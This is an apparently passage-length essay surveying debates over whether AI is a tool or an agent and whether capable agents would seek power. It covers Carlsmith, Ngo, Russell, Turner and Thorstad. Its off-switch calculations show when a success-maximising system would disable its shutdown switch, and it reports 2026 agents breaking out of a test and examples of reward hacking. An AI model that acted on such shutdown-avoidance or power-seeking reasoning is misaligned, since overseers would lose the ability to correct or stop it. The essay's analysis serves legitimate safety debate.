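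Gwern's best example is advanced chess, where a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games, and the human's job shrank to preparing openings. Chess is unusually well suited to removing people, because a bad move harms nobody and the result quickly shows who was right. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change elsewhere, but he expects the pressure to remove people to persist.

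A system that can act has an advantage in learning because it can choose what to learn from. A fixed medical trial might give each of ten drugs to 100 patients. An adaptive trial with the same number of patients could try each drug on 20, drop the eight drugs that did worst, and have 800 patients left to compare the other two. Gwern applies the same reasoning to an AI system that chooses its own training examples or runs its own experiments. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting. As he says, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, and an owner might reasonably accept a system that performs slightly worse if it can do less damage.

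However, he uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's attention mechanism, which sets how much each part of the input affects the output. Every chatbot built on a transformer has this mechanism, including those that only answer questions. The learning argument is therefore good evidence that systems will choose what to compute and what data to gather, but weak evidence that they will pursue aims of their own in the world.

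The economic argument is stronger, and events have mostly supported it. Aguirre wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that general-purpose AI had so far behaved like an assistant, largely because it wasn't competent enough for people to trust it with complicated actions. By then, companies were investing heavily in autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

### Designs that would keep AI a tool

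Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could have superhuman abilities without being an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described AI as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. To design a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another might calculate the loads and a third might estimate the cost, and engineers would choose among the results. Other services would develop new services, so the collection could improve quickly, much as Good expected, without any one system having improvement as its goal.

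This resembles the way companies already build software, which is a point in its favour. But if people can combine services, somebody can add one that makes plans and calls on all the others. The result might behave as a single agent even though none of its parts would. Drexler essentially answers that people would have little need for such a planner, while Gwern's argument suggests that they would pay for one.

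Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would learn to explain the world but not to act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data and assign each a probability, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If three theories of a disease fit the evidence, the answer should reflect all three and the uncertainty about which is right. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a safeguard on other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

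A guard is useful only if there are agents to guard against, so the plan assumes that other people will build them. It also faces a version of Armstrong's problem. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after publication, it could favour self-fulfilling ones. The designers therefore have to make sure that the system isn't rewarded for the effects of its answers, which is Karnofsky's condition again.

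Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, would allow AI systems to have high levels of one or sometimes two of Tegmark's three powers (autonomy, generality and intelligence), but not all three. Developers who combined all three would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Milder rules would apply to a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, a self-driving car, or a very capable general system that cannot do much on its own. Aguirre doesn't claim that all the systems under the milder rules are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger.

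His proposal would spare lawyers and regulators from having to decide whether a machine has goals of its own. Its main weakness, which he mentions in a footnote, is that improving any of the three properties tends to improve the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The passive system he would permit and the autonomous one he would forbid could contain the same model and differ only in their harnesses. Aguirre suggests weakening a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the model less useful, so the economic pressure that Gwern describes would discourage both.

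### Formal tests for an agent

These designs are useful only if people can recognise an agent when they have built one. Most proposed tests start from the "intentional stance" of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He said we can predict what a thing will do by working it out from physics, by assuming it will do what it was designed to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what would be sensible given those. The third method, the intentional stance, works best for a chess program. Nobody can follow the electrons in the computer, but any player can predict that the program will take an undefended queen.

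*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the view roughly as saying that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent, only about how well we can model it as one. Dennett himself was somewhat less of a relativist, because he thought the patterns that make such predictions work exist whether or not anyone notices them.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" plans its way to a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

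P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

- P(agent) and P(device) are the probabilities that the observer gave the two explanations beforehand.
- P(behaviour | agent) is how likely the observed behaviour would be if the system were an agent. The observer doesn't know the goal, so this is an average over all the goals the agent might have.
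- P(behaviour | device) is the same figure for a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Imagine a small vehicle that always starts from the same corner of a grid of 25 cells. In ten runs, it stops at the same cell, X, every time. If it stopped at random, it would have a 1/25 chance of stopping at X in each run, and the probability of stopping there all ten times would be (1/25)^10, or about 0.00000000000001.

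Now suppose the vehicle seeks a particular cell and reaches it in 90% of runs. Nobody announced the target beforehand, so there is a 1/25 chance that it is X. The probability of the ten stops is then 1/25 × 0.9^10, or about 0.014, which is over a trillion times the probability under random stopping. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now be practically certain that the vehicle seeks X.

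But random stopping is a weak alternative explanation. A vehicle might instead carry out a fixed list of moves, such as four cells east and two north, and complete it in 90% of runs. If the list was equally likely to lead to any of the 25 cells, the probability of the ten stops is again 1/25 × 0.9^10. We therefore can't distinguish this vehicle from an agent on this evidence, even with a thousand more runs of the same kind.

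An obstacle would help tell the two apart. Suppose someone puts a wall across the usual route but leaves another way round. A vehicle that seeks X and can detect the wall should still reach X in about 90% of runs. One that follows the list will hit the wall, and may reach X by chance in, say, 1% of runs. If the vehicle reached X in all three of three runs, the evidence would favour the agent by 0.9^3 to 0.01^3, or 729,000 to 1.

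| Explanation | Probability of ten stops at X on the open grid | Probability of three more stops at X with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks a cell | 0.014 | 0.73 |
| Stops at random | 0.00000000000001 | 0.00006 |
| Follows a fixed route | 0.014 | 0.000001 |

An observer could still call the vehicle a device that follows a fixed route, with an extra rule for that particular wall, but each new wall would need another rule. If each rule takes ten bits to write down, and the observer halves an explanation's prior probability for every bit, as Legg and Hutter did for environments, each new rule makes the device explanation about 1,000 times less likely. The agent explanation stays the same length because "it is trying to reach X" already covers every wall. Calling something an agent is most useful when it reaches the same place in many different circumstances.

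The length of a description, however, depends on the language and knowledge of whoever writes it. An engineer who has read the vehicle's code may find the device explanation simpler than a passer-by does. This is one reason to accept the conclusion of *Agents and Devices* that the classification is relative to the observer. The method can also handle an agent that changes its goal, if it does so rarely. Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out, and a language model that can write anything is a much harder case. Later researchers have tried to measure experimentally how goal-directed current models are.

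*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes a causal test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer rewires the vehicle so that the command "east" moves it west. A vehicle that seeks X will start to issue different commands if it can detect the change, while one with a fixed list will issue the same commands and end up somewhere else. The test is stricter than observation alone, since someone has to alter the link between action and effect and see whether the policy changes.

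The test still leaves a choice about what to count as part of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But the engineer who designed the thermostat would have wired it differently for a cooler, so the engineer and thermostat together pass. The same choice arises with a language model. Its internal numbers stay fixed while people use it, but they would be different if actions had produced different effects during training.

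David Abel and colleagues made this kind of choice their main point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). An agent is usually supposed to have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt. They argue that each of these four properties can be judged only from some frame of reference. In the grid, a vehicle with a fixed list doesn't adapt to the wall. If we draw the boundary around both the vehicle and a technician who rewrites the list after each crash, the combined system does adapt. With an AI system, the boundary might enclose the model, the model and its harness, or the whole company that runs them.

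*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether a test of behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent. Even a stone can be interpreted as a perfectly successful agent whose goal is to lie still. Karnofsky had already remarked in passing that one could fit a goal to Google Maps or to any other set of actions.

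The label can still be useful. Speed also depends on the frame of reference, but a person standing in the road knows to measure an approaching truck's speed relative to the road. People who worry about AI want to know whether a system will find another way to its goal after they block the first one. Whatever we call it, the vehicle that seeks X will do this, unlike the stone.

### The case that present AI is a tool

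Harari argues that AI has already stopped being a tool. A person decides whether a knife cuts a salad or kills somebody, he says, while AI is a knife that can decide for itself. An obvious reply is that people set all of an AI system's purposes. Somebody writes the task, somebody chooses which commands the system may use, and a company decides what to reward in training. On this view, if the system causes harm, we should look for the person or company responsible, and talk of machines that decide for themselves makes it easier for that person or company to avoid blame.

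The reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that the system is only a tool. An estate agent sells a house because the owner wants it sold, but the agent still chooses whom to call, what to tell them and when to suggest a lower price. People didn't choose most of their basic desires either, which come from evolution and upbringing. An agent differs from a knife because it selects the means. This selection also matters most for the danger, because a goal that somebody else set can still give a system a reason to use means that nobody approved, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence.

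Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans make a better case for the tool view in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They think it is a mistake to ask when language models will become intelligent agents like us. They compare the models to writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use what others have learned. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, although the market has no goals. Similarly, a language model summarises an enormous amount of human writing. This explains why a model can give sensible advice about grief without having lost anyone. Their view puts the emphasis on who controls the technology and who gains from it.

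The comparison to a cultural technology such as a library is less apt for a model that companies have trained by reinforcement to complete tasks than for one that only predicts text. The trained model can try a second repair when the first one fails, which a library doesn't do. Markets and bureaucracies are also cultural technologies, and they can produce results that none of the people in them want and are often hard to stop. If AI turns out to be a cultural technology, the danger would be closer to Butler's than to Tegmark's, since people could lose control to a system that has no aims.

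### Autonomy as a property of the deployment

If one model can be the core of both a chatbot and an agent, it makes little sense to ask how autonomous the model is. Kevin Feng and colleagues argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. They defined five levels by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | Example: repairing a shop's payment page |
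|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and asks for help with single lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the system share the work and hand parts of it back and forth |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and asks the user for advice or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The system works alone and asks only at risky points, such as before it touches customer data |
| 5 | Observer | The system does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

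Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) similarly treats autonomy as something that the model, the user and the product produce together. The user's actual role can also differ from the official one. For example, a manager who is officially an approver but approves 300 requests a day without reading them is acting as an observer.

A system can also be autonomous without being very intelligent, as a robot vacuum cleaner is. Testing a model alone cannot show how autonomous it will be, and a developer can truthfully describe a model as a tool even if a customer turns it into an agent within hours. Laws that apply only to developers or only to customers would cover only part of this process. Aguirre proposes making everyone responsible for a dangerous system jointly liable and letting them divide the costs among themselves.

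The people who deploy a system can only partly determine its autonomy. A rule that it must ask permission works only if the system can't get around the rule. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test in July 2026 had more autonomy than anyone had meant to give them. The ability to find a way out comes mostly from the model, so permission settings alone can guarantee less as models become more capable.

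## The argument that a more intelligent agent would be a threat

An AI agent that slips past a permission setting has caused a security problem, but it would take much more to endanger humanity. It would have to pursue something that conflicts with human control, and be able to get it. Richard Ngo set out his second-species argument for expecting this in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four of these things will happen:

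1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals are misaligned, so they aim at outcomes that we don't want and that compete with ours.
4. They gain control of humanity's future.

Stuart Russell calls his short version of the argument the "gorilla problem". Gorillas and humans descend from common ancestors that lived millions of years ago. The gorillas' survival now depends mostly on what humans decide, and Russell doubts that we should put ourselves in their position.

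### What the comparison with gorillas leaves out

Joseph Carlsmith examined the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People also steer the training of AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did not steer the evolution of humans. Scholars disagree about how far intelligence explains human dominance.

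The comparison also assumes a motive. Gorillas lost much of their forest because people wanted timber and farmland and cared little about gorillas. An equally clever species with no use for the land would have left the forest alone. Ngo accepts something like this in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, where he attributes human success partly to "our relentless drive to survive and thrive". The argument therefore depends mostly on its premises about goals, which are the ones he is least sure of. He is most confident that people will build highly intelligent AIs, followed by the premise that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and finally that they would pursue large-scale goals at all.

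He expects large-scale goals because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and a goal learned in training may be broader than anyone intended. For example, a company might train a system to raise a shop's sales over one week. The system might learn that goal, or it might learn to raise sales with no limit of time or place. Both goals would earn the same reward in training. A system with the one-week goal has little use for control over humanity, since gaining it would take too long to help.

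Ngo expects misaligned goals because human desires are complicated and our methods of shaping an AI's goals are crude. This can go wrong in two ways, and there are small examples of both. First, a developer may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, the reward may be right, but the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and when its designers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

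Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks these examples show far too little. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument works only if a system cares so little about humans having control that it would take control from them. He adds that the examples come from very simple agents, while language models contain a great deal of information about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, a plan Russell had imagined for a superintelligence, it gave sensible moral reasons for refusing.

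A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. But Thorstad's test shows that ignorance of human values is unlikely to be the cause of a catastrophe. Anyone who expects one therefore has to explain why a system that understands those values would act against them. The usual explanation combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence.

### Orthogonality and the off switch

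The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Carlsmith illustrates it with suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. Making a machine programmed to lose more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to discover that it ought to win. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals might nonetheless tend to go together in practice. Training a system for a task presumably makes some goals much more likely than others. The thesis therefore removes a reason to expect a more intelligent machine to be kind, but doesn't show that it would be hostile.

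Instrumental convergence is supposed to close this gap. The shared means that Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed include staying switched on, gaining resources, keeping one's present goals and improving oneself. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to prevent its own shutdown because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*).

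Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first, in which case it fails. It could disable the switch, but the time this takes would lower its chance of success from 90% to 88%.

| What the system does | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Disables the switch | 0.9 − 0.02 | 0.88 |

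A system that chooses whatever makes success most likely will disable the switch whenever the probability of success multiplied by the chance of a shutdown is greater than what it gives up by disabling it. Here, a 3% chance of a shutdown would be enough, because 0.9 × 0.03 is 0.027, but a 2% chance would not. The calculation doesn't involve fear of death, and it is the same whether the task is making coffee or curing malaria.

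The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can reverse it:

- **Only success counts.** If the system also cared about leaving the switch alone, and gave this more weight than the 0.07 it gains by disabling it, it would leave the switch alone.
- **Nobody notices.** If there were an 8% chance that people would catch the system tampering and shut it down, its probability of success after disabling the switch would be 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.8096, slightly less than 0.81.
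- **A shutdown counts as failure.** Designers could credit the system with 0.9 whenever somebody switched it off. Leaving the switch alone would then score 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, which beats 0.88. However, this system would have no reason to report a broken switch, and if the credit were too generous it would have a reason to provoke a shutdown.
- **The system knows exactly what its goal is.** Russell wants to remove this assumption.

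The example also assumes that anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what promoting a goal means, and questions whether existing accounts can support the conclusion that a more intelligent agent would be dangerous.

### Russell's uncertain machine

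Russell proposes building machines that aim at what people want but are uncertain what that is. Such a machine could infer from its owner's move to switch it off that it is probably doing something the owner doesn't want.

With the same numbers, suppose the result of the task is worth +1 if the owner wants it and −1 if it is harmful, and the owner would use the switch in exactly the 10% of cases where it is harmful. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from the good cases and nothing from the others. If it disables the switch, it also completes the harmful tasks and expects only 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.70, so it now has a reason to leave the switch working.

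This reason depends on the owner's judgement. If the machine thought that more than about 61% of the owner's shutdowns would be mistakes, as might well be true of a toddler's, it would do better by its own standards to disable the switch. The machine's uncertainty may also shrink as it learns about the owner, until it can learn almost nothing more from how the owner uses the switch. That would be harmless if it had learned correctly, but if its picture of human wishes was wrong in a way that more evidence couldn't correct, it could become confident and still be wrong. There is also no established way to give a language model this kind of goal.

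Russell's proposal still matters to the argument because it shows that the wish to avoid shutdown follows from intelligence combined with a certain kind of goal, not from intelligence alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether training gives real models such goals.

### The power-seeking theorems

Someone might hope to show that most goals are of the dangerous kind, so that a system would probably have one unless its designers were very careful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to make this precise. They model the world as a set of states, and an agent moves between them and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

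POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state that the agent is in now, and R(s) is its reward there. The formula subtracts this reward because the agent can no longer affect it.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.
- V*(s, γ) is the total reward, discounted in this way, that the agent would collect if it acted perfectly from now on.
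- E is the average over all the goals that the agent might have, each of which assigns rewards to the states differently.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit.

Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so it gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With ten states to choose from, the average would be 10/11, so if we measure power by this average, a switched-off agent has very little.

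The theorems rely on counting goals. Imagine an agent that must end up in one of three final states: switched off, in a workshop or in a library. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states, each representing a different goal. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of the six, so an agent that acts perfectly stays on in the other four. If there were 100 final states, being switched off would be best under only 1% of the arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for a large class of environments. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed and a ghost to the player's left. Going left ends the game, while going right leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most ways of scoring the game favour going right.

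The result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) applies to agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. The paper notes that even superhuman systems rarely act perfectly in complicated environments. Its step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. It also says that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power, as the paper defines it, would take power away from others. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from perfect agents to ones that learn.

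Thorstad's main objection is that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which goals a system will have. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four are crimes, but a decent person is still unlikely to commit one, because upbringing doesn't instil values at random, and neither does AI training.

He also shows that the count depends heavily on how we describe the options. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with 98 harmless ones, in which the agent counts different numbers of sheep and can never leave. With the workshop and the library, that makes 100 final states, and 98% of the possible arrangements favour counting sheep. If the theorem describes real agents, designers can easily get them to choose a harmless state. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we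 can infer little from "off" being only one state.

I think this objection shows that the theorem fails as a forecast, but it doesn't affect Russell's coffee example, which doesn't depend on counting possible goals. Companies train agents to complete tasks, and an agent can complete almost no tasks while it is switched off. The coffee example is therefore the better reason for concern, but it applies only to goals that give no weight to anything except the task.

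### Wanting power and taking it

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to get it because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad makes the same point about robbing a bank. He has many uses for the money, but he also cares about other people and the law.

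Gallow tested the idea by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He asked which choices she would be more likely than chance to make if she followed standard decision theory. He found that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve her present desires, or give her more options later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, if her only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

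The biases can also conflict. A plan to gain power usually opens up more options, which counts in its favour, but it also leaves more to chance, which counts against it. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. His method has the same weakness as the theorems, since nobody picks an AI's desires at random, but this weakens the arguments on both sides. Anyone who infers danger from our ignorance of a machine's goals therefore has to answer his result.

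There is also the question of how far an AI would go to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't usually try to destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. In the off-switch example, the system gains 0.07 by disabling the switch. If it had to kill someone to get the same gain, it would do so only if it valued that person's life at less than 0.07.

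People who expect the worst can answer that states and bank customers also hold back because they might be caught, and a superintelligence might not have to worry about that. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports part of this answer. It finds that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but limited use for prediction, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Gallow would reply that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises. This is right about moral drawbacks, but less convincing about the risk of failure, which should usually fall as an agent becomes more capable.

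### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they state it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

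Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program imagine it realising that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To have either thought, it must think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

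Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied that it could consider the thought but would have no reason to act on it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which considers caring about ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI offering to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return for the switch.

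This account answers the charge that the argument is invalid by holding that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. To outwit people, a machine has to predict what they will do. That requires it to understand their morals but not to share them, just as a fraudster can understand honesty without being honest.

The argument still rests on the factual assumption that the machine judges everything by one fixed goal. Häggström admits that his defence of this is somewhat circular. When a biologist suggested that the paperclip maximiser might come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that it would then never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Southan, Ward and Semler also dispute the assumption. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being good at choosing means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. People often have several conflicting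 goals and give some of them up after thinking about them. A system that learned from human writing may resemble people in this respect more than it resembles the paperclip maximiser.

That would make the machine less single-minded, but not necessarily safe. Häggström points out that reflection would reliably lead a machine to morality only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. Even then, the results might be bad for humans. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace humans with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram of matter.

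### Whether power matters more than intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should worry about an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than its intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but their tools and accumulated knowledge make them far more powerful. An AI system's power likewise depends on what people allow it to control. Companies and governments can therefore limit that power without limiting the system's intelligence, for instance by giving each system only the access its task requires and by monitoring what it does.

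They also doubt that a system with badly misaligned goals would ever get much power. A firm tries new software on minor jobs first, and it would not let a system run the factory if that system had ordered a million paperclips when someone asked for a box. This is a good answer to the cruder stories, in which a machine is clever enough to conquer the world but takes every instruction literally.

The distinction between intelligence and power is less reassuring if a machine can wait before seeking power. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals might have reason to behave well for years after its release, until seeking power was worth the risk. Its good record would lead people to trust it with more. Restrictions can also fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had granted them. And because tools and knowledge came largely from human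 thinking, intelligence is one way to acquire power, even if the two aren't the same.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Carlsmith's argument relies on AI outperforming people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, rather than on intelligence in general. Ngo says that whether misaligned AIs would gain control depends partly on how quickly AI develops, how tightly people constrain it and how well people cooperate with each other. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether people would keep restrictions that were profitable to remove.

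### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Someone who finds each step of the argument plausible may still doubt the conclusion because there are so many steps. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The dangerous systems in his argument make plans, understand what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

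| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
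| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously, since lower and higher guesses for the premises gave him estimates from about 1% to 40%.

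Small changes to the probabilities have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the result to about 12%, while subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2%. Someone who thinks that the first two premises have already come true would get about 10% from the other four.

Adding steps to a prediction can make it look unlikely, a trick Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". It works because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. They may also fail to imagine fully what it would mean for the earlier steps to be true. If power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the usual safeguards would clearly have failed, and the estimate for the next step should take that into account. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody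 built a dangerous system out of curiosity when there was little incentive to do so.

Carlsmith discusses all three problems. He tried to test whether the number of steps affected his estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, since he was already used to thinking about the longer version. He also notes that short arguments can hide assumptions and long ones can exaggerate them. The number of steps is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of catastrophe, but not to ignore the possibility, because even 5% would be an enormous risk if the estimate were sound.

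### Harm from a tool

AI could still be dangerous even if these objections are correct, because a system can do great harm without having goals. Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument for existential risk, still think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Bad design can harm people even when the software only gives advice. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. A doctor who relied on the program might have delayed treatment when it gave no alert.

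Misuse can turn a good tool into a dangerous one. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described changing a drug-design program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making such substances is difficult, so this was not a working weapon. But the program met every ordinary condition for being a tool, since it only produced a list and people would have had to do the rest.

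Ngo adds that better AI could help attackers more than defenders in computer security, or concentrate economic power among fewer people. He thinks researchers haven't studied such changes enough to say how they would cause lasting harm. These changes could happen even if AI had no goals of its own, so proving that AI is only a tool would not rule them out.

Carlsmith sees an important difference between these dangers and a misaligned agent, which could actively resist efforts to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people containing it. A faulty sepsis alarm doesn't resist either, and the hospital can switch it off. When someone misuses a tool, the resistance comes from that person.

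## What other species and human history show about intelligence and dominance

An AI system that resists people would not necessarily beat them. Those who expect it to win usually point to what humans have done to other animals. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, from the research group AI Impacts' catalogue of arguments about AI, states the factual premise of this argument, which is that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it because they are more cognitively capable. Hardly anyone disputes that humans tend to get the land. Biology and anthropology offer a good deal of evidence on whether cognitive ability is the reason.

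### Elephants, moths and the number of cases

AI Impacts also lists objections to the idea that greater intelligence leads to dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any clear sense, and a calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Ravens could be another example of intelligence without dominance, since their abilities are similar to those of great apes according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Among animals, intelligence is a poor guide to which species controls which.

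A defender can answer that elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, and that intelligence may matter only above the level at which a species can plan and organise. This is plausible, but it leaves humans as the only evidence. Gorillas, tigers and wolves all lost their land to humans, so together they are closer to one observation than to three. Besides intelligence, humans have skilful hands, language and a readiness to cooperate with strangers, and it is hard to tell from one case which of these unusual features was responsible.

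Humans, who are physically weak apes, gained control over the habitats of much stronger animals, mostly without bearing them any ill will. This shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how probable a second one is. To estimate that, we would need to know whether AI systems resemble early humans in the respects that mattered, which the two sides disagree about.

### Apes and small children

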